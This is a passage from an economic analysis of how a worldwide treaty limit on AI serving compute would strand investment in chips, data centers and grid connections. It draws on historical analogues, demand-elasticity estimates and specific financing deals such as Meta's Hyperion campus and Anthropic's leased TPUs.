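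Owners shipped machines abroad, especially to the United States and Kazakhstan. The American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and by December total mining was back near its previous peak. Miners outside China earned extra profit while fewer machines were running, because Bitcoin's software issues about the same number of coins however many machines compete for them. Some Chinese miners seem to have hidden their operations, since Cambridge estimates put China's share back up to about 21% by January 2022.

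The machines kept much of their value because the ban covered only one country and they could be moved abroad, unlike the Chinese buildings and power connections. Chips might also keep much of their value under a serving limit that left out major countries and allowed exports, but under a worldwide limit their owners would have no unrestricted country to send them to.

#### Ethereum's change of method

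On September 15, 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped using mining to secure its transactions. Its miners, who used mostly GPUs, all lost that work on the same day. The network had run at roughly 900 terahashes per second, a measure of mining speed. Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative for the same hardware, rose from about 60 to a peak of around 300, so it absorbed roughly a quarter of the displaced capacity. Its mining rewards did not grow to match, and most miners paying ordinary electricity prices soon lost money.

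This is the closest of the four cases to a worldwide limit, since relocation could not help and the alternative use quickly became overcrowded. It was harsher than a cap in one way, because it ended the old use completely. But most of the hardware was gaming cards, which millions of households could buy. The GeForce RTX 3080, which launched at $699 in 2020, sold for more than $1,000 early in the year of the change and still sold for around $500–600 that autumn. Much of the fall in price came before the change, as cryptocurrency prices dropped and card supplies recovered.

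Data-center accelerators don't have that household market. Many are modules that have no video output and need special boards, power and cooling. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, got out of mining by renting out GPUs for other work. It could do so because demand for AI was about to take off, but a serving limit would cap that demand.

#### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US export rules for China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, but it recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

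The H20 case shows how a rule change can affect chips that are finished or on order. The rule covered one product and one destination, and customers elsewhere were short of computing, but Nvidia still wrote off most of the expected loss, partly because the H20 was a deliberately weakened chip and buyers with a free choice preferred other models. Accounting charges are also cautious by design, and the later sale suggests the chips were worth more than the books showed. A worldwide limit would affect better chips but leave fewer buyers for them.

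#### The telecom fiber bust

Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed, and many went bankrupt after 2000. Tyco built an undersea network for around $3 billion and sold it to the Indian company VSNL in 2005 for $130 million, about 4% of its cost. A transatlantic cable that cost 360networks more than $800 million sold for about $18 million, roughly 2% of its cost. In 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22 billion when it went bankrupt.

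Much of the fiber came into use over the following decade as internet traffic, especially video, grew. In 2011 another network operator, Level 3, agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion including debt. Investors who bought cheaply and could wait did well, but the original investors had already lost most of their money.

Owners of telecom fiber all had a surplus at once and no outside market, as data-center owners would under a worldwide limit. But no law prevented them from using the fiber, which lasts for decades in the ground. Buildings and grid connections could also stay useful until a limit ended, but accelerators could not. The AI boom is also much larger relative to the economy. Telecom investment averaged 0.8% of US gross domestic product over 1996–2003, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, less than a third of the average share projected for AI.

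### How much owners might recover

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, not market forecasts. Each range is an idle asset's estimated remaining value after a worldwide limit idles a large part of serving capacity, as a share of its value just before the limit.

| Asset | Likely useful life | Training and resale still allowed | Training also limited and transfers barred |
|---|---|---|---|
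| Accelerators | 3–6 years | 20–50% | 5–20% |
| Networking and other hardware | 5–6 years | 20–40% | 5–15% |
| Buildings with cooling and electrical systems | 15–40 years | 30–60% | 10–30% |
| Grid connections and substations | 30 years or more | 60–90% | 50–80% |

The upper half of the first range for accelerators assumes that training demand holds up, but it might not, because developers train models largely to sell access to them. The 5–20% range is based mostly on the use of accelerators as spares. Tyco's 4% shows that prices can go lower when owners must sell quickly. But the fiber companies had large debts and little income, while most hyperscalers could afford to hold their chips.

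Buildings keep more of their value where a company that still trains models wants the space. The low end of their range is roughly what they would be worth as warehouses or if partly converted to hold ordinary servers. The value of a grid connection probably depends more on its location than on the terms of the treaty.

A new one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, of which about $23.5 billion goes on racks of accelerators and $4.5 billion on other computing hardware. An owner whose campus is still worth $41 billion when the limit idles it would recover about $10–22 billion if training and resale are still allowed, and about $3.5–10 billion if they are not.

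## How much of this capital would a binding limit strand?

The stranded value S of a chip, building or grid connection is what it would have been worth without the limit, minus the most its owner can get from it under the limit:

S = V − max(P, U)

V is the present value of the income, after running costs, that the asset would have earned without a limit. Later income is discounted because it is worth less today. P is the asset's value if it keeps serving users under the limit, and U is its value in other uses, such as training or resale.

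Suppose a chip would be worth $20,000 without a limit and $6,000 in other uses. If its owner gets no permit to serve, $14,000 is stranded. If the owner gets a free permit and scarcity raises the chip's value to $26,000, the stranded value is −$6,000, which means the owner has gained from the limit.

Estimating V requires a forecast of rents, running costs, the share of time the chip is in use, and its remaining life. P depends on whether the owner has a permit, what the permit cost, how much the limit raises prices, and how long it lasts. Without a permit, P is only the value of waiting for repeal. If a chip has three years of steady income left and the discount rate is 8%, it loses 36% of its value by sitting idle for the first year. An owner could also train models until repeal and then return to serving, in which case the value of the best overall plan replaces the larger of P and U.

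### A one-gigawatt campus

The $41 billion campus consists of $28 billion of computing equipment and $13 billion of buildings and power infrastructure. Suppose the owner writes off the equipment evenly over five years and the rest over 25. Book value, the cost not yet written off, stands in for V. The table shows what happens if a limit idles 40% of the campus, using the recovery ranges estimated above for each type of asset.

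| Billions of dollars | After two years | After four years, no chips replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 16.8 | 5.6 |
| Buildings and power | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Total book value | 28.8 | 16.5 |
| Book value of the idle 40% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Stranded if training and resale are still allowed | 5.2–8.5 | 2.7–4.6 |
| Stranded if training is also limited and transfers barred | 8.4–10.4 | 4.5–5.8 |

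The losses shrink quickly because the chips lose value quickly. By the fourth year, buildings and power make up two-thirds of the remaining value. A real owner would probably have bought new chips by then, which would raise the losses again.

S&P Global (2026) cites a capital cost of $25–30 billion per gigawatt for a data center built for serving, as of September 2025. At the midpoint of that range, every figure in the table would be about a third lower, if the mix of assets were the same.

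Book value is a convenient but sometimes inaccurate stand-in for V. Suppose the $28 billion of equipment earns a return of exactly 8% a year over its life. If its income is the same every year, it is worth $18.1 billion after two years, more than its book value of $16.8 billion. If its income falls by 20% a year as better chips appear, it is worth $13.7 billion. Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected income to fall roughly this way because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply. Rents for the older H100 rose instead. In March 2026, Barkr's index of used-GPU prices was 18% above its July 2024 level. At prices like these, a sudden limit would destroy more market value than an estimate based on book value would show.

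The loss also depends on which chips the owner turns off. A B200 performs roughly 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, but in late November it rented for about 3.2 times as much, according to EconoTimes. Under a ceiling on operations, an owner with both would turn off the H100s first and give up about 29% less rent per unit of computing than if it turned off B200s. Buildings are harder to divide because an owner can't sell 40% of a cooling system, so an owner with five campuses would do better to close two than to run all five at 60%.

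### Why the remaining capacity could gain value

So far the calculation has ignored prices. If a limit takes away 40% of serving, customers compete for the other 60% and the price rises. How much depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price, the quantity customers buy is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price. Cutting the quantity to a fraction k of its old level then multiplies the price by k^(−1/e) and total revenue by

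k^(1 − 1/e)

The table applies this to a cut to k = 0.6. Its last column assumes that 100 chips each rent for $2.95 an hour and cost $0.50 an hour to run, and that the whole price rise goes into the rent. Before the limit, the chips together earn $245 an hour after running costs.

| Elasticity e | Price, as a multiple | Revenue, as a multiple | Hourly income of the 60 chips still running |
|---|---|---|---|
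| 0.5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | $462 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 | $265 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.77 | $199 |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend as much as before and get 40% less for it. Chip owners' combined income, after running costs, rises slightly because they no longer pay to run 40 of the chips. At these running costs, it rises whenever the elasticity is below about 1.16.

The AI industry has already seen a milder version of this. When new supply fell short of demand in early 2026, owners of H100s collected higher rents on chips they had bought years before. Similarly, Van Nieuwerburgh argues that if shortages of chips or power hold back construction, existing data centers could become more valuable because they face less competition, while investors in the delayed projects lose.

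But a legal limit differs from a chip shortage, in which every working chip is scarce. If a limit idles 40 chips out of 100, chips are plentiful and permission to use them is scarce, so the extra income goes to whoever holds the permission.

If the elasticity of demand is 1, two companies with 50 chips each might both earn $122.50 an hour before the limit. If each then receives 30 free permits, each earns $132.50. If one receives 50 permits and the other 10, the first earns $221 and the second $44. If the government instead auctions the 60 permits, the owners of the 100 chips bid against each other until a chip with a permit earns little more than one without. Nearly all of the $265 an hour that the companies would have earned together with free permits then goes to the government. All 100 chips lose most of their value, including the 60 still running, so a limit that idles 40% of the hardware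 can strand far more than 40% of its value.

Existing contracts also delay the gains. A company that rented out its chips for four years at a fixed price cannot raise the rent when serving becomes scarce, so its tenant benefits until the contract ends. In the 2026 shortage, SemiAnalysis expected companies with short contracts to gain soonest.

### What is known about the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a measurement. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Several companies often serve the same open-source model at different prices, so the researchers could hold model quality constant while comparing how many tokens each company sold as those prices changed. When one company charged 1% more, it sold about 1.11% fewer tokens (standard error 0.22).

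That is the elasticity facing a single seller. When one seller raises its price, some customers buy the same model elsewhere, but they couldn't avoid the increase that way if a worldwide limit raised every seller's price. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. Part of the response may not reflect customers' choices, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper sellers. Demand could respond more over several years, since companies need time to decide how much to rely on AI.

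A sale in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence for a higher elasticity. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that discounts of up to 60% on OpenAI's Terra model and 90% on its Luna model raised their daily token use 5.6 and 13.8 times, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. In the six days after half-price access ended, customers used 38% more tokens a day than during the sale, so growth was evidently strong enough to hide the effect of price.

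SemiAnalysis describes demand as relatively inelastic for now, reasoning that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, prices can rise a long way before customers give them up. That may be true of programmers, but much of the evidence is the firm's own experience, and a customer whose average return is five times cost will still have some uses that barely cover their cost. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that demand from independent developers is highly elastic, while companies that have built AI into their products respond much less to price. As those companies account for more of the market, a given cut in supply should raise prices by more. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how the paper classifies users, not on measurements of how they respond to price changes.

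The elasticity for computing is also probably higher than for tokens, because users can switch to smaller models that need fewer operations. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, finds that the cheapest group of good models scores 84% as high as the premium group on an intelligence index, at 1–5% of the cost. Price is only a rough guide to computing use, since premium models may carry larger profit margins, but users seem to have plenty of room to economize.

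The elasticity seems most likely to be somewhat below 1 in the first months of a limit, and it could well be above 1 after a few years. For the market as a whole, the evidence doesn't rule out either 0.5 or 2.

### Serving capacity without a limit

A worldwide estimate needs a baseline for how capacity would grow without the limit, and past growth provides one. Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. If serving capacity is set to 100 at the end of 2026, that trend would take it to 330 a year later and 1,090 the year after.

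Planned spending suggests slower growth. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' spending at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, and forecasts about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and $1.2 trillion for 2028. If the same computing costs 25% less each year and AI's share of spending stays constant, capacity would rise from 100 at the end of 2026 to about 220 at the end of 2027 and 390 at the end of 2028.

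The estimates below use this slower path and assume that customers would have bought all of the capacity. Tunguz reports that in July 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the company to still be short of capacity in 2027 and called demand for 2028 striking. Jassy is not a neutral source, because Amazon sells that capacity, but rising rents also suggest strong demand.

### Capital at stake worldwide

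Vanguard's figures for 2024–2026 give total spending of $1.43 trillion. With the same write-off periods and mix of assets as the campus, about $1.19 trillion of that would remain on the books at the end of 2026. If three-quarters is for AI, as assumed earlier, the AI portion is $0.9 trillion. Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so dividing by 0.71 gives about $1.26 trillion for all owners.

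An estimate based on electric power is higher. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. At $41 billion per gigawatt, spending in 2026 would add about 20 GW. The combined 50 GW would cost $2.05 trillion new, or about $1.7 trillion after the same percentage write-off. The real cost was probably lower, because many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 went into buildings that cost less than a new campus.

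Companies are also bound to accept more capacity. The five largest have about $2.3 trillion of leases and purchase commitments, of which perhaps $1.7 trillion is binding and for AI. Vanguard's figures coincidentally also imply $2.3 trillion of spending across 2027 and 2028. The high case therefore assumes that the companies must accept all the capacity due by the end of 2028. The low case assumes that they can cancel or renegotiate half of it, leaving roughly the additions due in 2027. Neither case scales these commitments up to include other owners, because many neoclouds are building capacity that a hyperscaler has already promised to rent.

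Half is a reasonable guess for the share of AI computing that goes to serving, based on data from one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing about equally in 2025 between serving and research and development, including training. OpenAI may not be typical, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the AI computing in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

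| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital already installed worldwide | $1.26 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| AI commitments that owners cannot escape | $0.86 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Share of both for serving | One-half | One-half |
| Serving capacity after deliveries (end of 2026 = 100) | 220 | 390 |
| Share of idle assets' value that owners recover | 40% | 20% |

The recovery rates are near the middle of the ranges for the two-year-old campus. The low case allows training and resale, while the high case restricts both.

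### Three limits compared

Suppose governments impose a worldwide limit without warning at the start of 2027, and everyone expects it to outlast the chips. The limit could take three forms: a freeze that holds serving at 100, slow growth that lets it rise by 25% a year to 156 at the end of 2028, or a cut that lowers it to 60.

Under a freeze, owners would probably install some of the new chips and turn off old ones. Whichever chips they run, they will have paid for capacity they didn't need, so the estimate counts the cost of the surplus deliveries as idle capital. Under slow growth, owners could use 56 of the 120 units still to be delivered in the low case and 56 of the 290 in the high case. The cut would idle all the deliveries and 40% of what is already installed.

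| Limit | Idle capital, low case | Stranded value, low case | Idle capital, high case | Stranded value, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at installed capacity | $0.43 trillion | $0.26 trillion | $0.86 trillion | $0.69 trillion |
| Growth of 25% a year | $0.23 trillion | $0.14 trillion | $0.70 trillion | $0.56 trillion |
| Cut of 40% | $0.68 trillion | $0.41 trillion | $1.20 trillion | $0.96 trillion |

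These figures are illustrative and proportional to the serving share. They would all be a third lower if the share were one-third, and a third higher if it were two-thirds.

In both cases, a freeze would strand well over half as much capital as a 40% cut, because most of the capital that the cut would idle has not been delivered yet. For the same reason, the amount stranded depends more on how firmly the contracts bind the companies than on the exact value of today's data centers. Companies that could escape every commitment would lose little or nothing under a freeze.

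The amount stranded also depends on whether "installed" includes chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were operating. The other fifth were presumably in transit, in storage or waiting for power. If a similar share was waiting at the end of 2026, a freeze that allowed only the chips already running would strand roughly another $0.1 trillion.

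If permitted serving grew slowly, at 25% a year, it would pass 220 in the middle of 2030, so every chip in the low case would have a legal use again after about three and a half years. By then most of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives, but the buildings would not.

Turning off the oldest chips first would reduce the losses from a 40% cut, but not by much. If capacity had been growing by 3.3 times a year, chips more than a year old would make up only about 30% of the total, so owners would have to turn off all of those and some newer ones.

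The table leaves out higher prices, which could matter more than anything in it. Compared with the path to 390, a freeze would leave customers with about a quarter of the computing they would have had at the end of 2028. At a demand elasticity of 1, they would spend as much on that quarter as on the whole. Permit holders could then gain more than the owners of idle equipment lose, even with hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware unused. At an elasticity of 2, revenue would be about half its level without a limit. A constant elasticity is a useful approximation for a moderate cut, but at 0.5 it implies a price 15 times as high here, and people would find substitutes or give up long before that.

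The estimate also omits the value that training chips would lose if developers trained less.

### Would a downturn have destroyed the value anyway?

A skeptic could object that the baseline assumes the boom continues. If demand would have collapsed in 2028 anyway, a limit imposed in 2027 would only bring investors' losses forward.

It is reasonable to worry about a downturn. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the big cloud companies was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, which put spending on course to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Companies can't keep that up for long without outside money. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that earlier infrastructure booms, from railroads to telecoms, often ended in financial stress when demand fell short of expectations or credit tightened.

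Suppose that in the low case, where capacity reaches 220, there is a 30% chance that demand falls to 90 by the end of 2027. If demand falls, a freeze at 100 idles nothing and a cut to 60 idles only 30 units. On average, the freeze would then idle 84 units instead of 120, and the cut 121 instead of 160. The estimated losses should therefore be 30% lower for the freeze and about 24% lower for the cut. Rents would also be lower in a downturn, so the idle units would be worth less. The objection justifies reducing the estimates, but most of the loss would remain even if a downturn were fairly likely.

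This deduction applies to estimates of V based on cost or book value, such as the ones above. If V comes from market prices instead, buyers have already allowed for the chance of a downturn, and a further deduction would count it twice.

The limit might itself cause a downturn. A lender who sees governments force a borrower to idle half its chips may stop lending to data centers in general, and projects that the limit allows could then fail for lack of money. Those losses should be attributed to the limit, even though they would look like the result of an ordinary credit crunch. The baseline should include only downturns that would have happened without the limit.

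### Would the companies be better off?

Wenger goes further in *Continuations*, arguing that an agreed slowdown would be good for every AI company. He sees the companies as stuck in a race that destroys capital, because none can slow down alone without losing ground. Some of the companies seem to think this way. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, quotes Alphabet's Sundar Pichai telling investors in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting".

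The argument is strongest for chips that nobody has bought yet. Suppose an H100 costs $2.45 an hour to own and 50 cents to run, so its owner breaks even at a rent of $2.95. If an agreement keeps capacity 40% lower than it would have been, the rent rises to $3.81 even at an elasticity of 2. Each chip then makes a profit of 86 cents an hour, and the companies save the cost of the chips they didn't buy. In this simple model, they gain at any elasticity, much as an oil cartel gains by pumping less.

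The cost of owning chips that companies have already bought is sunk. At the same elasticity of 2, a 40% cut reduces the owners' combined income by 19%. Wenger's ceiling on new data centers is much closer to a freeze or slow growth than to a cut. Under that ceiling, the companies' answer would depend largely on how much they had already promised to buy, which was a great deal by the end of 2026.

Wenger's reasons also conflict with each other. If businesses are years away from making full use of current models, demand for computing is weak, and the companies would gain from spending less but could not charge more. If Jassy is right that demand exceeds supply, they could charge more but would also be turning away paying customers. The companies might benefit in either case, but by quite different amounts.

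The claim is hardest to defend as a statement about every company. Nvidia would sell fewer chips. A company that ordered late could end up with leases but no permits, while a rival with a large installed fleet collected the higher prices. Developers that rent their computing might pay more for it. A company that expects to win the race also has more to lose from a pause than one that is behind.

Wenger also thinks a stock market correction now would be better than one after the credit bubble has grown. That could be true even if the limit strands several hundred billion dollars, because a slowdown would prevent further bad investments, though it would also prevent good ones. The argument therefore depends on whether competition has pushed spending beyond what the industry as a whole can earn back. Rents were still rising in November 2026, which suggests that it had not yet done so, at least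 for existing chips.

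## Which owners, lenders and guarantors would take the losses?

The worldwide limits compared above would strand between $0.14 trillion and $0.96 trillion of investment. Contracts determine who bears that loss, which often falls on someone other than the company that uses the chips.

Suppose a company owns a data center worth $100 million. It owes $60 million to senior lenders, whom it must repay first, and $20 million to junior lenders, whom it repays next. The remaining $20 million belongs to its shareholders. If a limit cuts the data center's value to $70 million and the company fails, the shareholders lose all of their $20 million, the junior lenders lose $10 million, and the senior lenders lose nothing. If the value falls to $40 million, each group loses $20 million.

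A guarantor pays before the lenders it protects lose anything. If one of the company's suppliers had guaranteed up to $15 million of the senior debt, the supplier would pay $15 million in the second case and the senior lenders would lose only $5 million. The total loss would still be $60 million.

Lenders also differ in what they can claim. A lender to Microsoft has a claim on everything Microsoft earns. But many data centers and chips belong to special-purpose vehicles, companies each created for one project to own the assets and owe the debt. Their lenders can usually claim only the assets, the rent and any guarantees.

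### Paying from cash or borrowing against chips

Meta (2026) reported in January that its operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, of which $43.6 billion was left after capital expenditure. Its long-term debt was only $58.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, advertising supplied $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue, and interest payments were less than 1% of revenue. If a limit idled $10 billion of Meta's chips, shareholders would bear the loss, and advertising would still easily cover the interest on Meta's bonds. The danger would be much greater if the treaty counted the ranking of ads and posts as serving, because the limit would then reduce the advertising income that funds the rest of the company.

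CoreWeave has no other business that could absorb the losses. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest expense of $846 million, or 23% of revenue. CoreWeave expects capital expenditure of $37–39 billion this year, nearly three times its expected revenue. If a limit reduced revenue by a fifth and costs stayed the same, the quarterly loss would double from $709 million to about $1.4 billion.

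Neoclouds also borrow against their chips, which would be poor collateral under a serving limit. Suppose a neocloud borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After two years it owes $48 million, and the chips have a book value of $60 million. If the limit still allowed training and resale, the chips would sell for an estimated 20–50% of book value (the range given earlier), or $12–30 million, and the lenders would lose $18–36 million. If the limit also restricted training and transfers, the lenders would lose $36–45 million.

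The lenders therefore depend heavily on CoreWeave's customers, who have signed contracts worth $132.5 billion. But Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026). Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, also found that one CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. Even if every customer pays in full, the lenders on that loan need CoreWeave to find new business for the last two years.

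Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* puts the deal at $6.3 billion, which is less than 5% of CoreWeave's contracted revenue. The deal would help if CoreWeave lost a few customers, but not if it lost most of them.

Oracle is between Meta and CoreWeave. It has a large software business, but its AI expansion depends heavily on OpenAI, which has made large commitments to buy computing from it. In February 2026, S&P rated Oracle BBB, compared with AA− for Meta and B+ for CoreWeave (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Data Centers*). Two one-notch downgrades would take Oracle below investment grade, the minimum that many bond funds and insurers require. Some of them would then have to sell its bonds, even if Oracle had never missed a payment.

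Meta's capacity to absorb losses has also shrunk. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Revises Meta Outlook to Negative Amid Spending and Cash-Flow Uncertainty* (2026). S&P expects Meta to spend more than $225 billion in 2027. It also expects Meta's cash deficit to peak at $71 billion that year and its debt to reach 1.3 times annual earnings by 2028, according to Rijo's *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (2026). S&P has changed its outlook for Meta's rating from stable to negative, but a one-notch downgrade would leave the company well within investment grade, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

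A limit could improve Meta's cash flow for a while. As of March, Meta's non-cancellable purchase contracts required it to pay only about $48 billion in 2027. It has signed more contracts since, but much of the $225 billion may still be optional. If a limit gave Meta a reason not to spend the optional part, it would have more cash to pay its lenders, even as its existing chips lost value.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

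Hyperion, the larger of the two projects in which Meta holds 20%, is a two-gigawatt data center that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own the other 80%. The owners expect to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. A vehicle called Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds to finance the project, which Van Nieuwerburgh values at about $30 billion. The debt therefore equals roughly 90% of the project's value, and without other support, a loss of more than a tenth of that value would make the owners' stake worthless.

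The $27 billion doesn't include chips. At the $28 billion per gigawatt estimated earlier, Meta would need to spend about $58 billion on computing equipment to fill the campus. The campus opens in 2029, so a limit in 2027 would probably come before Meta had bought most of that equipment, but the buildings are much harder to cancel.

Lenders wanted a tenant for 20 years, but Meta wanted to be able to leave sooner. The solution was a series of four-year leases. Meta must pay about $12.3 billion under the first ones, which start in 2029, and can then renew up to four times. It also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if it leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed sum. If G is the guaranteed value and F is what the campus is worth when Meta leaves, Meta owes

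max(0, G − F)

Meta's guarantee, G, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was decisive in attracting lenders.

Suppose that G has fallen to $24 billion by 2033, when the first leases end, and that the campus would be worth $22 billion without a limit. If Meta leaves for its own reasons, it pays $2 billion. If a worldwide limit has cut the campus's value by 60%, to $8.8 billion, Meta pays $15.2 billion. Adding the first four years' rent brings the total to $27.5 billion, about a quarter of the cash Meta's operations generated in 2025. Meta could afford that, especially over several years.

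The bondholders would then probably lose nothing, because the parties set the guaranteed values high enough to repay the bonds. Blue Owl's investors could still lose much of their equity. Meta might prefer to renew for another four years, especially if it expected governments to lift the limit soon. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta will either pay more rent or face a possible guarantee payment, yet neither appears on its balance sheet. Accounting rules require Meta to record a guarantee payment only when it becomes probable. A limit could make it probable years before Meta had to pay, and Meta would then have to record a large new liability all at once.

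The guarantee is capped and conditional. It covers only the first 16 years of operation, so it may not help if a limit on electric power prevents the campus from opening. Meta is also the developer and bears the risk of delays and cost overruns, but the contracts determine whether it could escape those duties if a new law stopped the project.

Meta (2026) announced a similar deal in July for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, which should start to open in 2028. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80%, the debt is $12.5 billion, and Meta guarantees up to about $13 billion. The two guarantees together start at about $41 billion.

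### Why the guarantees would cost most under a limit

A company that guarantees the value of one building can usually expect other tenants to bid for it. Under a worldwide limit, those tenants would have empty space of their own. They might also leave rented buildings before the ones they own, as Van Nieuwerburgh expects if demand for computing falls.

Suppose 20 campuses each have a residual value guarantee. In an ordinary year, one tenant leaves and its campus sells for $2 billion less than the guaranteed value, so the guarantors pay $2 billion. Under a limit, ten tenants leave, and each of their campuses sells for $12 billion less than the guaranteed value because there are few buyers. The guarantors pay $120 billion, 60 times as much. A lender who judged each guarantee separately, using ordinary sale prices, would badly underestimate the risk.

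Lease dates would spread out the payments. If governments imposed a limit in 2027, Meta would have to decide whether to leave El Paso around 2032 and Hyperion in 2033. By then the limit might have risen or ended. Guarantees on chips leave much less time for the limit to change.

The definition of value could also matter. Meta's filing bases the payment on the property's fair value, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh describes a sale followed by a payment for any shortfall in the price. Fair value and sale price should be close in a normal market, but if there are few buyers, an appraiser might value a campus at $12 billion when the best offer is $9 billion. Who loses the other $3 billion would then depend on the contract.

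### Anthropic's leased chips

In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

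The debt has three tranches, or layers with different claims on the same money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom covers what the two senior tranches are still owed after a sale, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders receive sale proceeds only after the senior lenders have received their $30 billion. The next table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with all of the debt outstanding. It leaves out interest and the vehicle's equity. The equity would be lost first.

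| Racks sell for this share of the debt | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | B lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $31.1 billion | 0 | $3.4 billion | 0 |
| 40% | $13.8 billion | $16.2 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $26.6 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | $29 billion | $4.5 billion | $1 billion |

The B lenders lose everything unless the racks sell for more than 87% of the debt. The senior lenders are safe in almost every case if Broadcom can pay. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes a narrower promise by Broadcom to cover missed interest payments. If that were its only obligation, the senior lenders would lose far more after a sale at 40%.

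The actual debt should be smaller for most of the deal's life. The lenders are releasing the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If a limit led to a default then, and the three tranches had grown in proportion, the dollar losses from a sale at 40% would be about 30% lower. Anthropic's payments will also reduce the debt over time.

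Anthropic might not default. With enough free permits, it could earn more than before and keep paying rent. The risk of default would be highest if it had few permits, or had to buy them at auction while still paying for idle racks.

The interest rates suggest that lenders saw little danger of a total loss. If the A2 notes were risk-free, the B lenders' extra 2.75 percentage points would compensate them for only about a 2.5% chance each year of losing everything. That 2.5% covers every cause of default, including a serving limit.

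Broadcom's promise could also weaken just when lenders needed it. Its ability to pay depends partly on its AI chip business, and a limit that led Anthropic to default would also reduce orders for new chips. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the insurers that guaranteed complex bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and got into trouble when many of those bonds failed at once.

Broadcom could probably absorb a $16.2 billion loss, but it might take on many more of these guarantees. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the Anthropic deal as the first in a program meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. If Broadcom backed all 20 gigawatts on the same terms, its guarantees could total roughly $580 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid.

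### Google's support for Fluidstack

Anthropic will house these chips in buildings rented from Fluidstack, a neocloud that leases space at five sites from separate project companies. Those companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The developers include TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which all started out in Bitcoin mining.

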